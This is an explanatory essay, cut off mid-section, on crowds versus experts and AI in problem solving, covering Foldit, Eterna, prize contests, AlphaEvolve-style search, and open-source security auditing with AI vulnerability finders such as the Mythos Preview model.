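A player called maithra asked on Foldit's forum, "Shall we stop folding proteins?" Foldit had already left CASP, which required groups to attempt every target in a category, including many too large for the game. It had moved on to protein design and electron density.

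Crystallographers' own software was affected too. CoSeC's *AlphaFold Revolution for Crystallographic Software* (2022) quotes no outsider on this. Its writer, Eugene Krissinel, leads the core team of a major crystallography software project, and he called the effect on structure-determination programs "significant, if not devastating". Someone with a problem like the monkey virus protease would now try an AlphaFold prediction before asking thousands of people. (That protease itself wouldn't be a fair test, because its structure has been public since 2011 and AlphaFold was trained on public structures.)

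Foldit then added AlphaFold to the game so that players could check whether a design was likely to fold as intended. In *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit*, a staff member, bkoep, applied it to 148 designs that the laboratory had already tested, 56 of them successful. Rejecting every design for which AlphaFold's confidence was below 80% would have kept 50 of the successes and raised the success rate from 38% to over 60%. By then, most science puzzles had fewer than 100 active players at a time.

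Since 2020 players have tried to design proteins that stick to coronavirus and influenza proteins. They have also designed small drug-like molecules. In *Drugit* (2025), players suggested several thousand molecules over ten rounds, and experts chose some to make and test. One attached to its target in the way the player had intended. This shows that the approach can work, but not that players are better than chemists or software.

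*Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (Petrides, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of players as repairers. The researchers gave players 58 poor-quality structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, then ran an automatic repair program on both the players' versions and the originals. In 43 cases, the program produced a structure of better overall quality when it started from the players' version. But this measure of quality covers things that Foldit's score rewards, such as avoiding collisions. The fit to the X-ray data showed no clear trend, improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in four. Some of the winning players had used only scripts and automatic tools, so software could probably do more of this work without players.

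### Human and AI design in 2025 and 2026

AI now handles each step that Foldit players used to do by hand when designing proteins. RFdiffusion generates new protein shapes. Baker's laboratory, which had helped create Foldit, introduced it in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023). ProteinMPNN then proposes sequences for a shape, and AlphaFold helps reject those unlikely to fold.

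The 2026 review *From Algorithms to Assets* reports that ProteinMPNN recovers 52.4% of a natural protein's amino acids from its shape, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta, and is more than 200 times faster. ProteinMPNN has also rescued designs that had failed in the laboratory. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that filtering with AlphaFold raised the success rate for proteins designed to bind to a target 8- to 30-fold.

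These figures compare AI with older software, not with Foldit players. They also can't be compared with the players' 47%, which counts proteins that fold, because a protein can fold without binding to anything. But a laboratory that wanted a new protein in 2026 would have little reason to start with a crowd. AI tools can produce candidates on demand, whereas a Foldit puzzle takes a week and depends on who is playing. *Where next for structural bioinformatics?* (2026) calls AI protein design a clear success with widely available methods, although getting designs to work in experiments is still difficult. More players wouldn't remove that difficulty, because the slow part is now the laboratory work.

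### Eterna

The game Eterna, released in 2011, is a second test of the same approach. Its players design RNA, a chain made from four kinds of building block. In a typical round, players start with a string of identical blocks and change them until the string should fold into a target shape (Rowles, 2013, *Power to the people*). Eterna's computed score is also imperfect, so researchers make many of the designs and test them.

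Players have done well in some of these tests. In *Community science designed ribosomes with beneficial phenotypes* (2023), their redesigned RNA for ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, outperformed computer-generated designs. Other comparisons are less clearly between people and machines. For *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* (2022), for instance, players submitted tens of thousands of designs and could use any algorithm.

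Software has since caught up with players on the puzzles. Earlier programs had solved 95 of the 100 puzzles in a standard set taken from Eterna. Cazenave (2025, *Eterna is Solved*) solved all 100 in less than a day by running 200 copies of a search program in parallel. On one of the hardest puzzles, 120 of the 200 runs succeeded, compared with six for a recent rival program. The program used an improved search method, not a neural network trained on players' moves.

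AI design programs are now working on harder targets. *KnitNet* (2026) uses OpenKnot57, a set of 57 RNA shapes that all contain pseudoknots, where pairings between different parts of the chain cross each other. A neural network predicts whether each design would fold correctly, much as an energy formula did for Cazenave's program. A fast search can exploit errors in either the network or the formula, as Foldit's players did with their stretched-out spirals, so researchers still need to test the designs in the laboratory.

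## Taking the best of many attempts: open contests

An open contest works much like a Foldit puzzle. Someone posts a problem and a prize, anybody can enter, and only the best entry counts.

Open contests are much older than the internet. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) recounts how the British Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, thought that only astronomy could provide one. The practical solution was a very accurate clock built by John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker.

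### Why the best of many can beat an expert

Suppose the quality of entries follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Call the average entry 0 and measure quality in standard deviations. The expected quality of the best of $n$ independent entries is:

$$E_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of entries worse than $x$. Any of the $n$ entries could be the best, and the other $n-1$ must all be worse.

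Now suppose a company has an in-house expert who reliably delivers a 2, which is better than about 98% of entries.

| Entrants | Expected quality of the best entry | Chance that at least one beats the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost 100% |

With 100 entrants, the company should prefer the contest, even though 97 or 98 of them will probably do worse than its expert. The benefit of adding entrants shrinks as the contest grows. The first 90 extra entrants raise the expected best result by 1.0, and the next 900 raise it by only 0.7.

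This works only if results vary widely. If the standard deviation were half as large, the best of 1,000 entries would be about 1.6, and the expert would win.

The best entry must also be easy to recognise. If the judges' errors are as large as the real differences between entries, the entry they pick from 100 will have an average quality of 1.8 instead of 2.5, and the company would do better to ask its expert. With 1,000 entries the average would be 2.3, but somebody would have to read them all.

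### Problems that companies couldn't solve

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems that 26 companies posted on InnoCentive. In most cases the company's own scientists had already tried and failed, sometimes for years. On average, about 241 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted a solution. The companies accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

That's a good result for problems that specialists had failed to solve. But companies have no reason to post problems their own staff can solve, so the result doesn't show that a contest generally beats an in-house laboratory. It also doesn't show how the best outside expert would have done.

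Some winners came from surprising fields. One company had consulted specialists inside and outside the firm about a puzzling result in a toxicology programme before a protein crystallographer solved it with methods common in her field. Another problem, about delivering a food-grade polymer, had four winners, each with a different approach. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist.

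The statistical evidence for outsiders is weaker than these stories suggest. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed 320 entrants, only 39 of whom had won, and asked how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each extra point raised the odds of winning by an estimated 3.3%, which was significant only at the 10% level. The average answer was 2.9, so the typical entrant was working fairly close to their own field. Being a woman had a much larger positive effect on the odds of winning, but that estimate is based on only seven female winners. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may have entered only when they were very confident.

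Nearly three quarters of the winners, and about the same share of the losers, based their entry at least partly on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. InnoCentive therefore seems to work largely by finding someone who already has much of the answer.

### A genomics problem with the biology removed

In the InnoCentive study, the experts had already failed to solve the problems. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) instead compared contest entries directly with working software written by experts.

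Immune cells build each antibody gene from a few shorter segments, adding, losing and changing some letters of DNA. Researchers want to know which segments a given gene came from. The organisers restated this as a puzzle about text. Contestants had to write a program that took 100,000 strings, each made of three pieces from three known lists, one from each, with some errors, and named the pieces. The organisers posted the puzzle for two weeks on TopCoder, a website for programming contests, with $6,000 in prizes. None of the 122 people who submitted code was a computational biologist.

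Thirty of them were more accurate than MegaBLAST, a standard general-purpose tool that got 72% of the segments right. Sixteen beat idAb, a specialised program by one of the paper's authors, which got 77%. Eight reached 80%, close to the maximum possible. The entries that were at least as accurate as these programs took an average of 89 seconds to process a million sequences, while idAb took 47 minutes and MegaBLAST more than four hours. The fastest entries took 16 seconds.

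So three quarters of the entrants couldn't beat the general-purpose tool on accuracy, and it didn't matter. But the entrants put in 2,684 hours altogether, well over a year of full-time work for one person. A specialist with a year to spend and a reason to care about speed might have done just as well. The programmers also could have done nothing without the organisers, who used their own expertise to translate the problem and build the test data.

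*Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019) describes three more contests in this area that produced large improvements over established algorithms.

### When more entrants help

The best-of-$n$ calculation assumes that people try equally hard however many rivals they have. But each extra rival lowers everyone's chance of winning, which gives them less reason to try. In some economic models, the ideal number of contestants is two.

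Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects in 9,661 small TopCoder contests. The site divided programmers into groups of up to 20, who competed for 75 minutes on the same problems as the other groups. Group sizes varied mostly by accident, for example because some people signed up but didn't appear, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller groups on the same problem. The average score was about 283 points, and the table shows how one extra competitor changed a group's scores.

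| Type of problem | Change in average score | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not clearly different from 0) |
| Needs one area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Needs several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Problems in a single area usually have a standard method. One such problem asked how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of submissions were correct. Extra competitors on a problem like this just discourage each other. Problems that combine several areas are less predictable. One asked programmers to find the chance of scoring in a simplified basketball game. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it, and one participant remarked that almost everybody had solved it differently. An extra competitor is useful here because they may try something new.

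Nearly all the groups had between 15 and 20 members, so these numbers can't predict what happens with 1,000 entrants. They do support limiting entry when the method is known and opening the contest to everyone when it isn't.

### What contests waste and what they can't reach

Of the 166 InnoCentive problems, 117 remained unsolved. Most of the work on the 49 that were solved was wasted too. At the survey's average of 43 hours per entry, about 1,640 entries took roughly 70,000 hours, or 1,400 hours for every problem solved. The companies paid only for successful entries, so a contest can be cheap for its sponsor even when it takes many hours of work per solution, counting the losing entries.

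Companies also can't post every problem. InnoCentive hid their names and made people accept confidentiality terms before seeing the details of a problem, but hundreds of strangers might still read those details. Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge that companies may have posted only problems with little strategic importance. A contest needs a clear test of success, so it doesn't suit a company that knows its product is failing but not why.

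Even a clear test can measure the wrong thing. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. More than 5,000 individuals and teams entered. According to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a participant's account, entrants had improved on Netflix's system by more than 8.5% within 18 months. Netflix published their scores on one set of ratings but based the prize on a second, secret set, so that nobody could win by exploiting quirks in the public scores.

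The winning entry blended hundreds of models, and Netflix never used the full blend. Amatriain (2013), who worked at Netflix, explains in *Big & Personal* that the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering work. By then Netflix had also moved towards streaming, where it could see what people watched and cared less about predicting their star ratings.

Netflix did get something useful from the contest, though people often describe the million dollars as wasted. An earlier team had won a smaller prize by combining 107 algorithms, after more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix adapted the best two to handle its 5 billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million, and was still using them in 2013. It got most of the practical benefit in the first year, and later entries mainly improved the score.

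### AI that makes thousands of attempts

A person may spend 40 hours on one contest entry, while an AI system can produce thousands and have a computer score them. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of candidate programs, asks language models to modify them, scores the results and uses the best ones as starting points for the next round. This combines a contest's many attempts with the step-by-step improvement of Foldit's teams.

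*The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set a new record on about 20%. It also reports that CodeEvolve, a free system that anyone can run, matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems.

Individual runs can be very unreliable. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, became known for finding an unusually large "cap set", a collection of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs found it, and treats this as a reproducibility problem. It is a problem for someone who can do only one run, but if each run has a 4 in 140 chance of success, 80 independent runs have a 90% chance of at least one success, and a computer can easily check each result for three points in a line.

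Attempts have become very cheap. The website Packomania keeps records for packing circles as tightly as possible, which makes it a permanent open contest. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that broke ten Packomania records for $28. Since July 2026, Google has also sold AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, who specify the code they want improved and get results within hours (Zhong, 2026, *Google's AlphaEvolve officially launches*, in Chinese). Newer systems can use a proof to test an attempt. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) used teams of AI agents and formal verification to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research.

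AI has also done well in contests designed for people. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, where programmers had ten hours to get the best score on an optimisation problem, an OpenAI entry came second to Przemysław Dębiak of Poland. That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the ICPC World Finals, the leading university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11. Two models generated candidate programs, and one of them chose which to submit.

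### One model many times, or many people once

Sampling one model many times doesn't give the spread of a varied human field, because the attempts share many of the model's errors. If the quality of any two attempts has correlation $r$, the expected best of $n$ is:

$$\sqrt{1-r}\;E_n$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.9, and the model's average attempt is as good as the average person's. The best of the model's 1,000 attempts then scores only 1.0, while the best attempt from ten unrelated people scores 1.5. The model would need about a million attempts to match those ten people.

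However, a strong model's average attempt may be much better than the average person's. If it matches the in-house expert's 2, the best of 1,000 attempts rises to 3.0. This beats the best of 100 people (2.5) but not quite the best of 1,000 (3.2), and the model's 1,000 attempts may cost less than one person's entry. People still win if the problem needs an idea that the model practically never produces, because more attempts then add almost nothing.

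Developers try to add variety, presumably because repeated sampling alone doesn't give them enough. CodeEvolve, for example, keeps separate populations of programs, stores solutions that differ from each other as well as those that score well, and uses several language models. But the circle-packing script did almost none of this and still broke ten records, so some problems need much less variety than others.

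Human contests could lose some of their variety too. If most entrants ask the same few models for ideas, their entries will become more alike, and 1,000 entrants may do no better than a much smaller number working independently.

AI's advantage is largest when a computer can score the attempts. On InnoCentive, company scientists judged the entries, and 58% of the problems required evidence that a solution worked in practice, for example that a compound stabilised an enzyme. Ten thousand AI suggestions for a stabiliser would be a burden unless somebody could narrow them down before testing. The other 42% asked only for a written solution. AI is a serious rival on those problems because so many winners had adapted existing work, which AI is good at finding. But a chemist who has already made a suitable stabiliser and never published it can still submit a solution that AI would not produce,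 however many attempts it made.

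## Looking for flaws: open-source security auditing

The sponsor of a contest needs only one good entry. Defending a computer program is harder, because an attacker may need only one flaw that everyone else missed. Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is the largest test of whether crowds can find security flaws.

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) argued for openness with the line "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. More fully, the law is that if enough people test a program and help develop it, someone will quickly identify almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone, who may be a different person. Torvalds told Raymond that finding the problem was the bigger challenge.

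Raymond's main reason was that people can debug in parallel. They have to talk to a coordinator but hardly at all to each other, so adding a helper creates little extra coordination work. More users also use a program in more situations. Contributors select themselves too, since anyone who sends in a sensible fix has already learned how the program works.

This argument works best for bugs that disrupt ordinary use. If a program crashes whenever someone prints a page, users will notice without reading any code. But a security flaw usually causes no trouble until an attacker exploits it, so even a million users may be less likely to find it than one person reviewing the code. Raymond's evidence was mostly that Linux ran reliably, which is weak evidence about security flaws.

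### How many people have to look

If each of $n$ independent reviewers has a chance $p$ of noticing a particular flaw, they all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Reviewers who read the code | Casual readers, ordinary flaw ($p$ = 0.001) | Casual readers, subtle flaw ($p$ = 0.00001) | Experts ($p$ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
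| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3% | almost 100% |

Only people who read the code count towards $n$, so a program with ten million users but ten casual readers is in the top row. Five of these experts (67%) do slightly better than a thousand casual readers, which shows that skill matters a lot too.

The formula also assumes that reviewers miss things independently. If 40% of flaws are of a kind that nobody in the crowd has learnt to recognise, the crowd will never find more than 60% of all flaws. Reviewers may also read less carefully when they expect others to check.

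Even 63% isn't very reassuring. In a program with 100 such flaws, a thousand readers would leave about 37 for attackers to find.

### Three old flaws and a planted one

| Flaw | Software | Time in public code | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (2014) | OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | About 2 years | One full-time developer and a few volunteers |
| Shellshock (2014) | Bash, which runs typed commands on many servers | About 25 years | One volunteer |
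| Log4Shell (2021) | Log4j, which keeps records for Java programs | About 8 years | A few volunteers with other jobs |
| xz backdoor (2024) | XZ Utils, which compresses files | About 5 weeks | One volunteer, and the person who planted it |

Huge numbers of people relied on all of this software, but hardly anyone maintained it. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* asks what chance other code has if OpenSSL can't attract enough reviewers, and proposes paying people to look. Heartbleed's discovery supports this. Nobody reported the bug for two years, and then a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently within weeks of each other. So it was probably easy to find for specialists who looked in the right place.

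We can't tell from famous failures how often public review fails, because the flaws that reviewers catch quickly don't become famous. But these failures do show that a project's popularity is a poor guide to how many people have read its code.

The xz case is different because someone added the flaw on purpose. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping xz's overworked maintainer and gained the right to publish new versions. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and warned others before the altered versions had reached most of the systems at risk.

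Open code helped Freund trace the problem, but he wasn't auditing xz, and part of the harmful code was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where reviewers normally look. His discovery was very lucky, and it fits Raymond's picture of curious users who notice odd behaviour much better than the popular picture of thousands of people reading code.

### Does code get safer as people keep looking?

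If reviewers are using up a limited stock of flaws, they should find new ones less often over time. Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually focused on security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. The first version in the study already contained 87 of them (62%), about what one would expect given that 61% of the final version's code also dated from that first version.

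Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, so the code was getting safer, but slowly. Half of these reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and a statistical model suggested that about a third of all the original flaws remained at the end of the period.

Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter note that vulnerability reports don't record how many people examined the software, for how long or with what skill. Rescorla had earlier found, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that searching barely reduced the number of vulnerabilities left to find. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of the Firefox browser. Both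 became more secure, although today's developers didn't necessarily write safer code.

Having more people change the code may also make it less secure. Meneely and Williams (2009) examined the kernel, or core, of a version of Linux sold by the company Red Hat. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This doesn't contradict Linus's law, which is about reviewing code rather than changing it. Large, complicated and important files also need more changes and attract more people looking for flaws, so the number of developers may explain only part of the gap.

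### Paying strangers or paying experts

In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays anyone who reports a genuine flaw. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) traces the idea to the browser company Netscape in 1995 and says the programmes' benefits are still hard to quantify.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs such programmes for other organisations. The number of flaws found grew as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers turned up about 2.1 times as many flaws. This is surprising, because one would expect the first researchers to find the easy flaws and leave fewer for everyone else.

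The paper's explanation is that each person can find only a limited number of flaws in one piece of software. Someone who knows a lot about passwords will find the password flaws and then run out of ideas, while a newcomer who knows about image files can look for different ones. Between a researcher's first find in a programme and the tenth, total rewards rise about 25-fold, but the chance of getting that far falls about 70-fold. Experienced researchers therefore do better by moving to another programme, and Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well.

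The advice is sensible, but the 1.10 is weaker evidence than it looks. The data came from rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. A company with many flaws will also attract many researchers. Adding participants can even make a programme less attractive to the company running it, according to a theoretical model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*.

The alternative is to pay a few experts to read the code from end to end. In 2016, five testers from the German company Cure53 spent twenty days on curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. They reported 23 problems, nine of which were vulnerabilities. It's hard to say whether a bounty would have found more for the same money, because bounty figures don't include the hours people worked unpaid. But a bounty may get no reports simply because nobody looked, whereas an audit that finds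 nothing is at least evidence that somebody competent examined the code.

### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Reviewers and auditors can only report the flaws they notice. Formal verification instead proves that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, and a proof assistant checks the proof. This has required too much expert work for most software. seL4, a verified operating system core, took 20 person-years.

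AI has made formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, much cheaper. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. For one library used with RISC-V chips, the proofs show that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

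A proof of this kind doesn't need a crowd of reviewers, but somebody has to choose the right property to prove. Heartbleed was a memory error, which such proofs are good at ruling out. Log4j's developers added its dangerous feature deliberately, so a proof that the program worked as designed would not have helped.

### Why open and closed code are hard to compare

*Is open source security a myth* found no significant difference between open and closed software in how vulnerabilities came to light or how vendors patched them. But the comparison covers only known flaws, and a product can have few of those because it is safe or because nobody has looked. The finding therefore doesn't establish whether publishing code makes it safer than keeping it secret.

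The counts also differ for reasons unrelated to safety. A company can find and fix a flaw in its secret code without telling anyone, while an open project's fixes are public. Even within OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter had to decide whether to count several related flaws repaired together as one vulnerability or many. Open and closed products also do different jobs and attract different attackers. A clean test would need public and secret versions of the same program, with equal numbers of equally skilled people attacking each, and no company has much reason to set that up.

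### AI as a reviewer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure important software first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), after a month most partners had each found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

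People had missed some of the flaws for decades. daily.dev's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing CVE count is still guesswork* mentions a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. The OpenBSD flaw must have been in the code for most of the years that Ozment and Schechter studied.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides an outside assessment to set against Anthropic's account of its own product. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means building a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but its advantage at finding them was less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits. An older model might have found many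 of the same flaws with that much spending.

Curl was a harder test, because people had already audited it heavily and run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws there, but only one was real, and it was minor. This result may reflect the state of curl more than the model's ability, since earlier reviewers had left so little to find. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Being able to build an attack helps with both, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real.

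AI removes the biggest weakness in Linus's law, which is that nobody reads most code. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in a few months, and AI can review the tedious parts that volunteers avoid. But running the same model a thousand times isn't equivalent to having a thousand reviewers, because the runs tend to miss the same flaws.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can help estimate how many flaws remain. If one reviewer finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common, the second found 30% of the first one's flaws. If that is typical, the second reviewer's 30 flaws are about 30% of the total, so there are around 100 flaws, and neither reviewer has found 42 of them. Two similar AI models might have 24 in common instead. The same calculation would then give a total of 50, with only four left to find, even if the true total is still 100. So when different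 AI systems keep reporting the same flaws, the code may be nearly clean, or the systems may just be alike. People who search differently are still useful as a check, even if they find far fewer flaws.

Outsiders can also do this work with other companies' models. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. The researchers worked in small groups with good tools rather than as a crowd.

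### Too many reports

Asking the public for bug reports works only if somebody can sort the good ones from the bad. Curl had run a bounty programme since 2019, which had helped find more than 80 vulnerabilities. Then people began sending in plausible but false reports generated by AI. According to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, the share of reports that were genuine fell from over 15% to under 5% in 2025. If each report takes three hours to check, the checking time per real flaw rises from at most 20 hours to at least 60. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

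A bug bounty gives people a reason to submit any report that might win it. When a report took days to write, few people bothered unless they had found a flaw. Once an AI could write one in a minute, people had no reason to hold back weak ones, and each took a volunteer an afternoon to read.

Better AI has replaced some of the nonsense with real flaws, but this hasn't made the maintainers' job easier. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes shows how far its open-source findings had got by 2 November:

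| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. (The rows don't nest neatly, because 3,225 of the reports went out without the outside check, some of them at the maintainers' request.)

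VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It counts only 217 fixes and more than 1,600 duplicates, and says that of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and hadn't yet judged nine. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the fix counts differ because VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has reasons to play down a rival source.

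The criticism is still partly right. The outside firms' 94% success rate covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and it includes correct reports that can still waste a volunteer's time because they are duplicates or describe flaws that maintainers see no need to fix.

### Finding, judging, fixing and deploying

Finding flaws now depends much less on having many people. A company with a good model can search more code than any group of volunteers ever has, and Anthropic says human review, not discovery, limits how many flaws it can report. People can still help when they know how a program behaves in practice, as Freund did, or think of a kind of flaw that the models overlook.

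Software can also help judge a report by running a demonstration of the flaw and checking whether the program fails. Deciding how much the flaw matters is harder, because that depends on how people use the program. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Judging severity requires the few people who know the project well, and a large crowd of outsiders can't easily replace them.

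Fixing flaws has the same problem. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the work of sorting security reports and patching flaws for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. One group that coordinates this work stopped all security operations for three weeks in September and October so that people could rest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that at Mozilla and Tomcat, a web server project, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. If that holds elsewhere, a project with one maintainer won't keep up with ten times as many reports.

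AI can also write patches. In three weeks, companies used an older Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code, where they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept the change. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. Credits pay for more AI work but not for maintainers' time, and somebody still has to decide whether to trust each patch. The xz attacker gained access by helping an overworked maintainer, so accepting every patch to clear the backlog would be risky.

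Deploying a fix takes the most people by far, because everyone who runs the software has to install it. Thousands of other products contained Log4j, often without their owners knowing, and a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Users also have less time to install fixes than they used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. When word of the PHP flaws leaked early, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

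Automatic updates install most security fixes on phones and browsers. A hospital or factory may have to test a new version on its own equipment first, and until its staff have done that, it makes little difference to them who found the flaw.

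## What coordination costs, in human groups and in teams of AI agents

Every extra person who looks for security flaws may also give a maintainer another report to read. Working together always creates extra work like this, and it can grow until adding people lowers a group's output.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's actual output as its potential output minus its losses, where potential output is what its members could achieve if they combined their abilities perfectly. Some losses come from lower motivation. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that people each pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. The other losses come from coordination, such as waiting, duplicating work and explaining things to each other.

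How much a group could achieve depends on how the task combines its members' work.

| Steiner's task type | The group's result depends on | Example | What an extra person does to the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of everyone's work | Shovelling snow | Raises it |
| Best-member (disjunctive) | The best contribution | Solving a riddle | Raises it if the newcomer might do best |
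| Weakest-member (conjunctive) | The worst contribution | Crossing a glacier roped together | Can only lower it |

If 20 people each have a 10% chance of solving a riddle, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But suppose they each write one part of a program that works only if every part is right. Even if each person has a 95% chance of getting their part right, the program has only a $0.95^{20}$ = 36% chance of working. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of the faulty parts and someone fixes them, the chance rises to 90%.

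Foldit and the open contests were best-member tasks, so thousands of bad entries did little harm. Kasparov's opponents faced something closer to a weakest-member task, because one bad move could lose the game.

### Who has to talk to whom

If everyone in a group of $n$ people may need to talk to everyone else, the number of links between them is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A group of $n$ people has $n(n-1)/2$ possible links, because each person can link to $n-1$ others and dividing by two avoids counting each link twice. Five people have 10 links, 20 have 190, and 1,000 have 499,500.

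If one person coordinates a group of 1,000, the group needs only 999 links. But the coordinator is part of every link, and hearing from each person for five minutes would take 83 hours. A hierarchy spreads this load. If a leader has ten deputies and each deputy looks after ten people, nobody in the group of 111 has more than 11 links. However, information passes through more people and loses detail on the way.

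A shared record, such as a forum, also needs only one link per person, but it doesn't reduce the reading. If 1,000 people each post one message a day and read all the others, they read 999,000 messages a day in total. Somebody therefore has to summarise the messages, as Irina Krush did for the World's chess team. A task that splits into independent parts needs fewer links, which is why Polymath8's pattern-searchers could ignore most of the project.

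### When small groups gain more than they lose

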